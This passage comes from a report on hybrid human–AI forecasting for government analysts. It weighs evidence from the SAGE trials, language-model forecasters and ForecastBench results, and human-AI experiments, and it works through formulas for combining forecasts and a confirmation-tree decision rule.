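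This may be right, but the table alone cannot establish it, because it defines skilled forecasters by the same scores it compares. Scores varied more in the model group than in any other group. Wider variation would make the best quarter's scores better and the worst quarter's scores worse, even if skill had no effect.

Better evidence comes from the competition's first season, in 2018. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied that season's unpaid volunteers on the SAGE platform. They measured each volunteer's skill on 126 separate questions that had no charts or models. They then compared volunteers who saw a chart and a model's forecast with those who saw only the chart, and estimated how far the model's forecast had shifted people's forecasts towards it.

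On average, people gave the model 14% of the weight and their own view the rest. Someone who put the chance of expensive petrol at 30% would move to about 34% after seeing a model forecast of 60%. The more skilled half gave the models more weight in general and were better at recognising the questions on which a model was likely to beat most people. Both halves relied on a model more when it confirmed what they already believed, especially the less skilled half.

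The 14% weight could equally reflect algorithm aversion or people's confidence in their own research, and Abeliuk and colleagues say they cannot tell the two apart with their method. Giving the models so little weight was not obviously a mistake, because they were often no better than the volunteers. The researchers' simulations suggest that people were right to rely mostly on their own judgement unless they had good reason to expect the model to do better.

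Beger and Ward, two of SAGE's model builders, found even less benefit in the same season. Their paper, *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018), reports that seeing a chart slightly improved a person's accuracy and seeing a model's forecast slightly reduced it. On the ten questions where the models did best, volunteers who had seen the model's forecast still did worse than those who had seen only a chart. The groups are hard to compare, because the organisers brought in paid workers partway through the season and put them in only two of the three groups. The volunteers with charts also did unusually well on questions that had no chart, so they may simply have been better forecasters.

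The 2019 trial provides little evidence on whether letting people adjust a model overcomes algorithm aversion, because participants hardly ever used the tools. The group that had them scored slightly better on average than the other SAGE groups, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, which were the only ones where the tools could have helped.

Training had a clearer effect. The SAGE team randomly assigned participants either to take a lesson of about 30 minutes or to read popular articles about forecasting. The lesson used a cartoon story to teach probability, explain how the models worked and show how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. Trained participants were more accurate afterwards (Cohen's d = 0.56), and the researchers checked that they had not been more accurate beforehand. Those who saw an animated version of the lesson did better than those who saw a static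 one. Because the lesson covered both probability and models, it is unclear whether participants became better at using a model or just better at forecasting.

### Mistakes on different questions

On the 153 questions where a direct comparison was possible, the best model was more accurate than the average human forecast but slightly less accurate than the best combined forecast from people who had seen no model. The model and the combined forecast did well on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3, which is promising for a hybrid forecast.

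Benjamin and colleagues examined many features of the questions and the data, but found none that clearly predicted whether the model or the crowd would do better on a given question. Late in the season, they trained a classifier to pick out the model forecasts that would beat the crowd. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.69 at spotting model forecasts that were worse than giving every answer an equal chance. The researchers thought this might have been good enough to filter out some bad forecasts if the trial had continued. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, later used 52 of the competition's questions to test a rule for settling disagreements between a person and a machine.

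Most of the very bad model forecasts came from bad data. Beger and Ward give the example of a 2018 question about how much oil Iraq would produce in May. The official figures were in monthly PDF reports that SAGE could not easily process, so it used another source, whose figures pointed to the wrong answer. Volunteers who saw the faulty chart together with the model's forecast had an average Brier score of 0.45. Volunteers who saw only the chart scored 0.07, perhaps because some of them had looked up the official figures. These averages come from only 21 and 5 forecasts, respectively, which is too few to measure how much a bad model forecast harms accuracy.

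Automatic data collection could also give the models an advantage. In 2018 they beat both volunteers and paid workers at forecasting counts of killings by Boko Haram and of hacking incidents. A person would have had to compile the data for these forecasts from records of individual events. There were only two questions of each kind, so this too is only a hint about where models help.

### Covering more questions with the same people

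Benjamin and colleagues accept that the gains in accuracy were modest, and conclude that the main advantage of a hybrid system is handling more questions without more people. They simulated spreading a crowd over more questions by removing participants at random and recombining the remaining forecasts. Accuracy fell as the crowd shrank, but less so when the combination included a model's forecasts.

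In the petrol example, the combined forecast moves from 42% to 54% when the number of forecasters falls from twelve to two, because the model's forecast then has more weight. This protects accuracy if the model is reasonably good, but if its data are wrong, there are fewer human forecasts to offset the error.

The conclusion fits the rest of the results, since the models added almost nothing to a full crowd but helped more when there were fewer forecasters. It is also relevant to intelligence agencies, whose pool of cleared forecasters will always be small. But the simulation only removed people from questions already in the trial. Nobody tested SAGE on a much longer list of questions, and the researchers describe the extent of the benefit as an open hypothesis.

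The benefit also depends on having a good model for the question. About 45% of the questions matched a single time series, and a minister's question about whether a government will fall would not have been one of them. The SAGE team built special models for some questions about elections and leaders' resignations, but it reports that its models for questions without a time series either covered very few of them or forecast poorly. The evidence for wider coverage is therefore strongest for prices, interest rates and event counts, and weak for the political judgements that take up much of an analyst's time.

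Some of the labour saving did not require a forecasting model. In another simulation, the researchers repeatedly dropped the least accurate participants as questions closed, and limited how many people could answer the popular ones. A plain average of the remaining 38% of human forecasts had a Brier score of 0.375, compared with 0.397 for a plain average of all of them. Keeping a random 62% of the forecasts made the score slightly worse, at 0.402. In the live trial, a system that recommended suitable questions to each participant also improved scores by about 7%. An agency with more questions than forecasters could first try assigning questions better, which would also work for questions that have no data series.

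Statistical models also create work. The SAGE team tried to cover as many questions as possible, and later decided that it should have covered fewer and spent more time on quality control. Finding an error often meant rebuilding a data series by hand from its source. An agency that used models to free people from forecasting would have to assign some of those people to check the data.

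## Language models combined with crowd and market forecasts

SAGE's statistical models needed a series of past figures, so they were little use on questions such as whether a government will fall. Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can work from news reports and answer almost any written question. The best forecasting systems built on them now score about as well as superforecasters on public benchmarks. But an agency that already has a crowd forecast needs to know whether adding an AI forecast would improve it. Even a very accurate AI forecast may add little if the system has mostly copied the crowd.

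### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model has no information from after its training data ends, so it needs a search tool to forecast current events. The strongest systems add several more steps. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

To answer the question about the government, the model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose the next query. It might first look up the coalition's majority, find a report of a possible defection, and then check how often such defections have brought governments down. Finally, it writes out its reasoning and a probability.

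A single run is unreliable because the model may miss an important article or start from a poor base rate, and its answers vary at random. The system therefore makes ten independent runs. Alur and colleagues first asked another model to read all ten forecasts and write a better one, but the result was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight. They had more success with a supervisor that identifies where the runs disagree and searches for evidence to resolve the disagreements. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when the supervisor reports high confidence in the change.

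The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, which Alur and colleagues attribute to the part of training that uses human ratings of the models' answers. They correct for this with Platt scaling, which here is equivalent to the extremizing formula with a = 1.73. This changes a forecast of 60% to 67% and one of 85% to 95%. If the original forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the correction makes it worse.

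| Version of the system | Brier score, 498 questions |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| Search, one run | 0.118 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.114 |
| With the supervisor | 0.113 |
| With the supervisor and the correction | 0.108 |

All the scores in this section use the 0-to-1 scale. Once the system could search, nearly half of the remaining improvement came from the final correction, which requires almost no resources.

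### The AIA Forecaster's results

Alur and colleagues tested the system on questions from a prediction market and on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute to compare AI systems with people.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price | AI and market combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.108 | 0.111 | – | – |
| ForecastBench, 76 market questions | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
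| Busy markets, 1,610 questions | 0.126 | – | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Live markets, 64 questions | 0.100 | – | 0.111 | – |

The differences between the system and the superforecasters were not statistically significant. The general public's median forecast scored 0.145 on the 498 questions, well behind both. The superforecasters' score is also based on the median survey forecast, with an average of eight answers per question. The system remained slightly ahead when the superforecasters' forecasts were also extremized, which makes the comparison fairer.

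The busy markets are the best test of a combination. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology and had an AI forecast each one as of five dates. The market price was more accurate than the AI, but a mix with about two thirds of the weight on the market beat both, with an error roughly 4% lower than the market's. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight was 12% to 47%, so the AI forecast probably contained information that the price did not.

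On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the best mix of the AI's forecast and the market price put 87% of the weight on the AI and scored worse than the AI alone. But the AI already had the price in its prompt, and it scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it (lower is better). The price had therefore improved the forecast by about 12% before anyone combined the two, contrary to Alur and colleagues' conclusion that it added nothing.

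Most of these results come from questions about events that had already happened, with later information hidden from the system, which is hard to do reliably. When the researchers asked a search service for information available in July 2024, it once returned a share price from July 2025. They estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and their checks suggest that this changed the system's score by less than 1%. Leaks mattered much more for another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which at first seemed to be the best forecaster on the busy markets. The researchers then found that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

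*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the claim to match superforecasters rests entirely on such past questions. The only live test used 64 markets, which Alur and colleagues agree is too few to distinguish the AI's accuracy from that of the market price. The evidence for the claim was therefore weak when they made it in November 2025, but there is now more evidence from questions that were still unresolved when the forecasts were made.

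### Where AI stands in 2026

Language models passed the general public first. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update on ForecastBench, that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, well behind the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

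*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This does not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, and the institute says only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

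Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts. AI systems have an advantage on these questions because they can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates, and 17 of them ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. These often concern one-off political events and are closer to an intelligence analyst's work. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on these too, the first AI to do so.

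Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of AI when the site launched a new AI benchmark in February (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus projected that AI would pass its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

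In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that tournaments such as the Cup are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. His caution deserves some weight because he has a commercial reason to praise AI. He still thinks AI is now close to human performance, mainly because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

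AI may still be worse at conditional questions, like the earlier one about a ceasefire under US sanctions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at such questions about a year ago. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think top superforecasters are still ahead. Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, so AI may be less useful to them than parity on ordinary questions suggests.

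### Good Judgment's reply and the copying problem

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, answered the parity claim on 24 July. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis on a forecasting forum, summarises the reply and tests part of it. Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, while AI developers had kept improving their systems since. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. ForecastBench includes a price with each market question, so a model can score well by repeating that price with small changes.

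Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and none was significantly more accurate than the price after a correction for the number of tests. This test was demanding because the price in the prompt was ten days older. But 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than if they had simply copied that older price.

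ForecastBench's own models are scored on the Brier Index, where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. The models typically scored 51.5% without the market price and 68.1% with it, but they would have scored 70.9% by submitting the price unchanged.

The copying objection is therefore strong against most systems on the leaderboard but weaker against the top one. Dominus tested Cassi's system separately, which was reasonable because the institute had already singled it out, and it beat even the newer market price. The superforecasters, who had also seen the older price, beat the newer one too. On the 57 of their market questions with known outcomes, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. A forecast close to the market price also doesn't prove copying, since two well-informed forecasters should often agree.

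The benchmark has other limits for an agency. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, but a minister may want to know how many refugees will cross a border. The institute plans to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026. The human score also comes from a survey that superforecasters answered once, so it can't show how they would do as a standing team that debated the evidence and kept updating its forecasts, as they did in the ACE tournament. The institute plans a new round of superforecaster predictions this autumn, which will remove the two-year gap but won't necessarily test a team.

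The comparison between AI and markets is less clear. According to Hindustan Times, the forecasting company FutureSearch has made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a large prediction market, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second case is a poor guide to typical accuracy, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and a $35 loss would have attracted little attention. Dominus also cites a Financial Times test in which AI matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The best systems may now beat market prices on some questions, but there is no good evidence that they do so in general.

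### When a weaker forecaster improves a better one

An agency need not choose between the AI and the market, even if one is clearly more accurate. Let A be the better forecaster and B the weaker one. Their typical errors, a and b, are the square roots of their Brier scores. Let r be the correlation between their errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. (Strictly, r is the average product of the two errors divided by ab.) If the combined forecast gives B a weight of w and A the rest, its mean squared error is

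(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

With no weight on B, this equals a². Adding a very small weight on B changes it at a rate of 2a(rb − a), which is negative only if r is less than a/b. B therefore deserves some positive weight if, and only if, the correlation of errors is below a/b. The best weight for B is

w = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

Suppose A's typical error is 0.30 and B's is 0.36. The threshold is 0.30/0.36, or 0.83.

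| Correlation of errors | Best weight on A | Best weight on B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% | 37% | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 79% | 21% | 0.087 |
| 0.83 | 100% | 0% | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | 129% | −29% | 0.088 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding the weaker forecaster cuts the mean squared error by almost a quarter, from 0.090 to 0.069. At 0.7, the reduction is only about 3%. The negative weight in the last row means that when B disagrees with A, the best forecast moves slightly away from B. An agency would need a lot of data before trusting a negative weight like that.

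Real forecasters' errors usually have a correlation much higher than 0.3, because an unexpected outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. If everyone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, everyone is wrong by 80 points. SAGE's figure of 0.3 was a correlation between accuracy scores, so it doesn't fit this formula. The AIA Forecaster's results on busy markets imply a correlation of about 0.81, below the threshold of 0.94. At 0.81, the formula gives the AI a third of the weight and the combination a score of 0.106, which match the figures Alur and colleagues reported.

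The same rule applies if AI becomes more accurate than the crowd. The crowd then becomes forecaster B, and its forecasts still deserve weight as long as its errors differ enough from the AI's.

### A test with weak models

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested how much value weaker models can add. They define relative competence as the value of a model given the forecast someone already has. Their main data were 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions from nine sources. Of these, 2,941 came from prediction markets, 1,513 from forecasting crowds, and 520 from data series, for which the researchers made statistical forecasts.

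The study used four freely available models from OpenAI and Meta, which are weak by 2026 standards. The models had no search tool and did not see the existing forecast. The combination rule learned how much weight to give each model and the existing forecast, using only questions whose outcomes were known at the time. It learned separate weights for each source of questions. If a source had few resolved questions, the rule blended that source's weights with the overall weights, equally at 50 questions. It then recalibrated the combined forecast. Until 150 questions had resolved, the rule returned the existing forecast.

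| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Combination, same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Combination, separate weights for each source | 0.0732 |
| Best of the more complex combination methods | 0.0730 |

The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, yet the main combination's was 3.35% lower (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). On these data, the improvement is small, reducing the typical error from about 27.5 percentage points to 27.1. The more complex methods had no statistically significant advantage, so an agency could reasonably choose the simpler rule, whose weights an analyst can inspect.

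The models helped most on questions with few participants. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the rule gave the models a combined weight of 20% on average, compared with 3% in the busiest quarter. Adding the models clearly improved forecasts on the crowd platform INFER and on Manifold, a play-money market, but the gain on the much busier Polymarket was indistinguishable from zero. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a large crowd has already found most of what a model could add, but they cannot be sure, because busy questions may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

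An agency's small crowd of cleared staff may resemble the cases where AI helped. The agency would also need a long time to collect 150 resolved questions of its own. It is hard to tell from the study how much a stronger model with search would add. The AIA Forecaster received a third of the weight even in busy markets, far more than the study's models did.

The result itself is also uncertain. The researchers generated the AI forecasts after the events, although they used only questions dated at least a month after the models' training data ended. When they repeated the test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar, but its confidence interval included zero.

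### Counting the same evidence twice

Tiwari and colleagues also ran a version in which the models saw the crowd's existing forecast. The models' individual accuracy improved, with the Brier score falling from 0.102 to 0.098, but the value they added to a combined forecast fell by 53%. The correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

Suppose an AI system reads a crowd forecast of 60% and returns 62%. An analyst who starts from even odds and treats the two forecasts as independent evidence would multiply their odds. The crowd's odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the AI's are 62/38, or 1.63, so the product is 2.45, or a probability of 71%. But this counts the crowd forecast twice, because the AI already used it to reach 62%. If the system weighed the crowd forecast sensibly, the right answer is 62%, and the AI's own research has raised the odds by only 9%.

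A plain average of the two forecasts would be 61%, which does little harm. Extremizing that average with a = 2.5 would raise it to 75%, because the formula is designed for forecasters who hold different information. An analyst may also treat the two as agreeing sources and raise the confidence rating from Moderate to High, when one is only a small adjustment of the other.

Whether to show the AI the crowd forecast depends on how the agency will use the output. If the AI's number will go straight to an analyst as the best single estimate, it probably should include the crowd's information. If a formula will combine the two forecasts later, the AI should make its own without seeing the crowd forecast. An agency can do both, since a second run takes few resources, but it has to label the two results and keep them separate.

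Even if the prompt leaves out a crowd forecast, the system may find it by searching. To get forecasts that did not use market prices, Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. News articles also quote market odds, and inside an agency a draft assessment might repeat a crowd forecast without naming it. To check later whether two forecasts were independent, the agency would need a record of the following.

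| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model, its version and the time of the forecast | A new version may make different errors, so old weights may no longer apply |
| Any forecast, price or assessment in the prompt, with its date | The AI output already includes this information |
| Every search and the documents it returned | Other people's forecasts can enter through a news story or report |
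| The probability from each run, before and after any correction | Otherwise the agency may extremize a forecast that the system has already extremized |
| Whether members of the crowd saw an AI forecast first | The crowd's number may then include the AI's |

For example, the AIA Forecaster's correction turns 60% into 67%. If an agency unknowingly applied the same correction again, the forecast would rise to 77% without any new evidence.

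Researchers do not always keep or publish such details. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps, including missing descriptions of the software around the model. An agency buying a commercial system should therefore require these records in the contract. The forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

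### Crowds and markets that rely on the same models

The crowd's independence is also at risk when its members use AI. Telling the Future, written by a forecaster, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

Sharing a model can make a crowd's average forecast less accurate even if it makes each member more accurate. In the earlier example of 100 forecasters with a typical error of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3, the crowd's average forecast missed by about 11 points. If a shared AI system cuts each person's typical error to 18 points but raises the correlation to 0.6, the average misses by about 14. These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to measure how much AI changes individual forecasts.

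An experiment with AI systems alone suggests that models gain more from reading each other's forecasts when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise. Groups of three different models, all with the same background information, improved by about 4% on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve and may have become slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm suggest that the copies shared the same biases and so gave each other no new perspective. The effect is small, and when each of the three different models had separate information, the improvement was not statistically significant.

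An agency could preserve some variety in its forecasts by asking people for their own before they consult an AI, and by recording which model they then use. It could also run models from several companies, but these draw on much of the same news, so their errors may still be closely related.

Prediction markets face a similar change. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told The Straits Times that AI forecasting systems would soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket. He sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. If he is right, market prices will mostly combine AI forecasts. Those prices may be very accurate, because traders lose money when they are wrong, but an agency could no longer treat them as a human check on its own AI.

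In a market with few traders, one person can also move the price with little money. Suppose a foreign government wants a coup to look unlikely and spends a modest sum pushing the coup's price from 40% to 20%. In a busy market, other traders could profit by buying at the false price, which would tend to push it back up, but in a thin market there may be nobody watching. An AI system that reads the price might then forecast 23%, and the two sources would seem to an analyst to confirm each other.

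A forecast that the AI made without access to the price would offer some protection against manipulation. If it stayed near 40%, the gap between the forecast and the price would give the analyst a reason to check who had been trading and when. The gap would not prove manipulation, because a trader with real inside knowledge could move the price just as sharply. Averaging the price over several days would reduce the effect of a brief manipulation, but the average would also react more slowly to genuine news.

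Tiwari and colleagues found that AI added most in thin markets, so an agency would have good reason to give the AI more weight there. The agency has less evidence on how much more weight to give a strong system. Alur and colleagues excluded markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded from their test of busy markets, and an internal market of cleared staff might well fall below that level.

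## Experiments on people who forecast with an AI

An agency will more often have one analyst working on the minister's question with an AI system than a crowd whose forecast it can average with the AI's. The analyst may see the AI's answer before forming a view, or write down a forecast first so that someone can compare the two. Researchers have studied both arrangements, mostly with paid volunteers. AI advice usually makes people more accurate, but rarely more accurate than the AI itself.

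### Forecasting with an assistant open

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts that 991 people made on 21 November 2023. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December and the rouble's exchange rate. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots.

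Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, with no internet access. The researchers instructed one to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and giving a range of uncertainty, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older and much weaker model, which was instructed not to make forecasts. Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message, and could then use it as much as they liked.

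The researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the true value, with lower scores being better, and rescaled the scores so that they could average them across questions.

| Assistant | Average person's error | Same, without the bitcoin question | Median-based error | Same, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
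| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

People with the superforecasting assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the overconfident one had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, although the overconfident one's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. One question asked for the computing power of the bitcoin network, and some participants may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. Without that question, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the results.

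Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many participants didn't know the right order of magnitude. When asked directly how many commercial flights would operate on 31 December, the overconfident assistant gave a figure 46% too high. Its users still had an average error of 0.03 on that question, against 0.39 in the control group. A poor estimate can help someone who would otherwise be guessing, but it would probably help less if given to an analyst who follows the subject and already knows the rough answer.

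The last two columns of the table concern crowds. With the bitcoin question excluded, the overconfident assistant made the average person more accurate but almost doubled the median-based error, from 0.15 to 0.28. This would be expected if a shared adviser pulled many people towards the same wrong number. The evidence is weak, because the result reverses when the bitcoin question is included. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers scored the median forecast or took the median of individual scores, and only the first would measure a crowd's accuracy. The researchers report no consistent harm to crowds.

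The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have done unaided. The researchers also did not score the participants against GPT-4-Turbo alone. They expected that the value of human involvement might be temporary, as it was in chess, where people could still improve on a computer's play for about a decade. GPT-4-Turbo is now almost three years old, and the best systems have since come close to superforecasters, so most of these participants would probably do better today by submitting one of those systems' forecasts unchanged.

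### How far people move towards the advice

People who see an AI's answer tend to move their own a long way towards it. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, then revised it after seeing advice. They gave the advice an estimated 55% to 65% of the weight in their final forecasts, depending on whether it came from a human expert or one of two kinds of AI. These estimates are imprecise, and a second measure gave a weight of 41% to 44% for advice from a human expert or a personal AI. Both ranges are far above the 14% that SAGE's volunteers gave to its statistical models, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

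When the AI is much more accurate than the person, moving only halfway toward its estimate leaves much of the person's error in place. Suppose an analyst's estimate of refugee numbers is 40,000 too high and the AI's is 10,000 too high. If the analyst moves halfway, the new estimate is 25,000 too high, which is better than before but much worse than the AI's.

Expertise does not prevent people from being swayed by an AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made their own estimates, saw an AI's and then revised. On average they moved 51% of the way to the AI's figure, whether or not it was better than their own. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure. Writing down a forecast first therefore doesn't protect the final judgement if the same person can then revise it, but it does leave a record that an agency needs to tell whether the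 revision helped.

Advice can also make people answer when they should admit ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, participants with advice still withheld judgement only 7% of the time, but the money made them more willing to override the AI, which improved their accuracy. For an intelligence analyst, "we don't know" is sometimes the right assessment, and collectors can use it to decide where to look. An agency that shows analysts the AI's probability before they form their own judgement may lose that information.

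### Three ways of using a model

These averages combine people who use a model in very different ways. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tried to separate these uses in a pilot study in Berkeley, California. In the main part of the study, 78 people, just over half of them students, formed 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each had one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten Polymarket questions, and each member then entered a separate forecast.

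Ming also tested the participants' reasoning ability and used questionnaires to measure curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking (considering other people's points of view). After the forecasting, Ming sorted the people who had used AI into three groups by how they had used it. Some adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. Others made a guess and used the model to check it. A third group went back and forth with the model, exploring what might make the forecast wrong while the model supplied data. The scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

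| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| People who iterated with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who checked a guess with the model | 9 | 0.317 |

The nine iterators beat every model, the best of which scored 0.046. Their score was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded its accuracy. The nine checkers did worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to every question. Weighting the three styles by the number of people in each gives an average of about 0.136 for everyone who used AI, which is barely better than the people without it and far worse than the models alone.

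Reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people who forecast without AI, but not among those who used it. Perspective-taking modestly predicted accuracy among the AI users (its correlation with error was −0.32, p = 0.04). Ming concludes that the traits that make someone a good solo forecaster differ from those that make a good partner for an AI. This is plausible, but with 42 AI users and several traits to test, one correlation with p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

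The comparison of styles is weaker still, as Ming acknowledges. Nobody assigned people to a style, so the iterators may have been better forecasters before they used the model. They scored much higher on humility and curiosity, and the people without AI who were humble and curious also forecast well. Ming classified the styles afterwards and doesn't report being blind to the scores. Team members also discussed the same ten questions, so nine people in a group are not nine independent observations. People who adopted a model's answer should have scored about as well as the model, but their error was nearly twice the models' average, which is hard to explain.

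Ming gives the name "Validators" to people who used an AI to check their own guess. The name could mislead an agency, because in human validation a person checks the AI's output. The Validators' poor score can be read as a hint that a model can make people more confident in a bad first guess, but it is not evidence against human validation.

A separate group of 30 people worked with a small model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Thirty percent of them iterated, compared with 21% of the main AI group. The people who might otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Users disliked the model, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding the AI's answer may encourage independent thought, but analysts could easily stop using such a tool.

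### Asking a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

Another way to keep the two judgements independent is to stop the first person from revising at all. Berger and colleagues propose doing this with a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. At least one person has therefore chosen each final answer, which matters to an agency that wants a human to be accountable.

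Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and all their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability hm.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − m)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h)mh.

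The tree is right with probability h² + 2h(1 − h)m, where h is the probability that a person is right and m is the probability that the AI is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 82.6% of the time, more often than either a person or the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time, so the agency would do better to use the AI's answer alone.

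The tree changes the AI's answer only when both people contradict it. Out of 100 questions, an AI that is right 80% of the time gets 20 wrong. Both people are right on 49% of those, so they correct 9.8 mistakes. They are also both wrong on 9% of the 80 questions the AI got right, so they change 7.2 correct answers to wrong ones. The net gain is 2.6 correct answers. When the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes fewer mistakes for them to correct and gives more correct answers for them to overrule. They then correct 4.9 mistakes and introduce 8.1, a net loss of 3.2.

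The tree therefore beats the AI when h²(1 − m) is greater than (1 − h)²m. Rearranging gives the threshold

m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

When people are right 70% of the time (h = 0.7), the threshold is 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%. This is also the chance that two such people are right when they agree. The threshold rises quickly with human skill, from about 69% when people are right 60% of the time to about 94% when they are right 80% of the time.

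The tree is easier to justify as a replacement for a purely human procedure. Three people who are each right 70% of the time are right 78.4% of the time when they decide by majority, and the tree does better than that whenever the AI is more accurate than a typical person. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the tree also needs fewer people, an average of 1.38 per question compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that stops once two people agree.

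### Shared errors and private information

Real errors tend to be correlated. The invented cases below show what this does to the tree. Each covers 100 questions.

| Case | AI alone right | AI mistakes corrected | Good AI answers spoiled | Tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent, people 70% right | 80 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 82.6 |
| The second person copies the first half the time | 80 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 76.3 |
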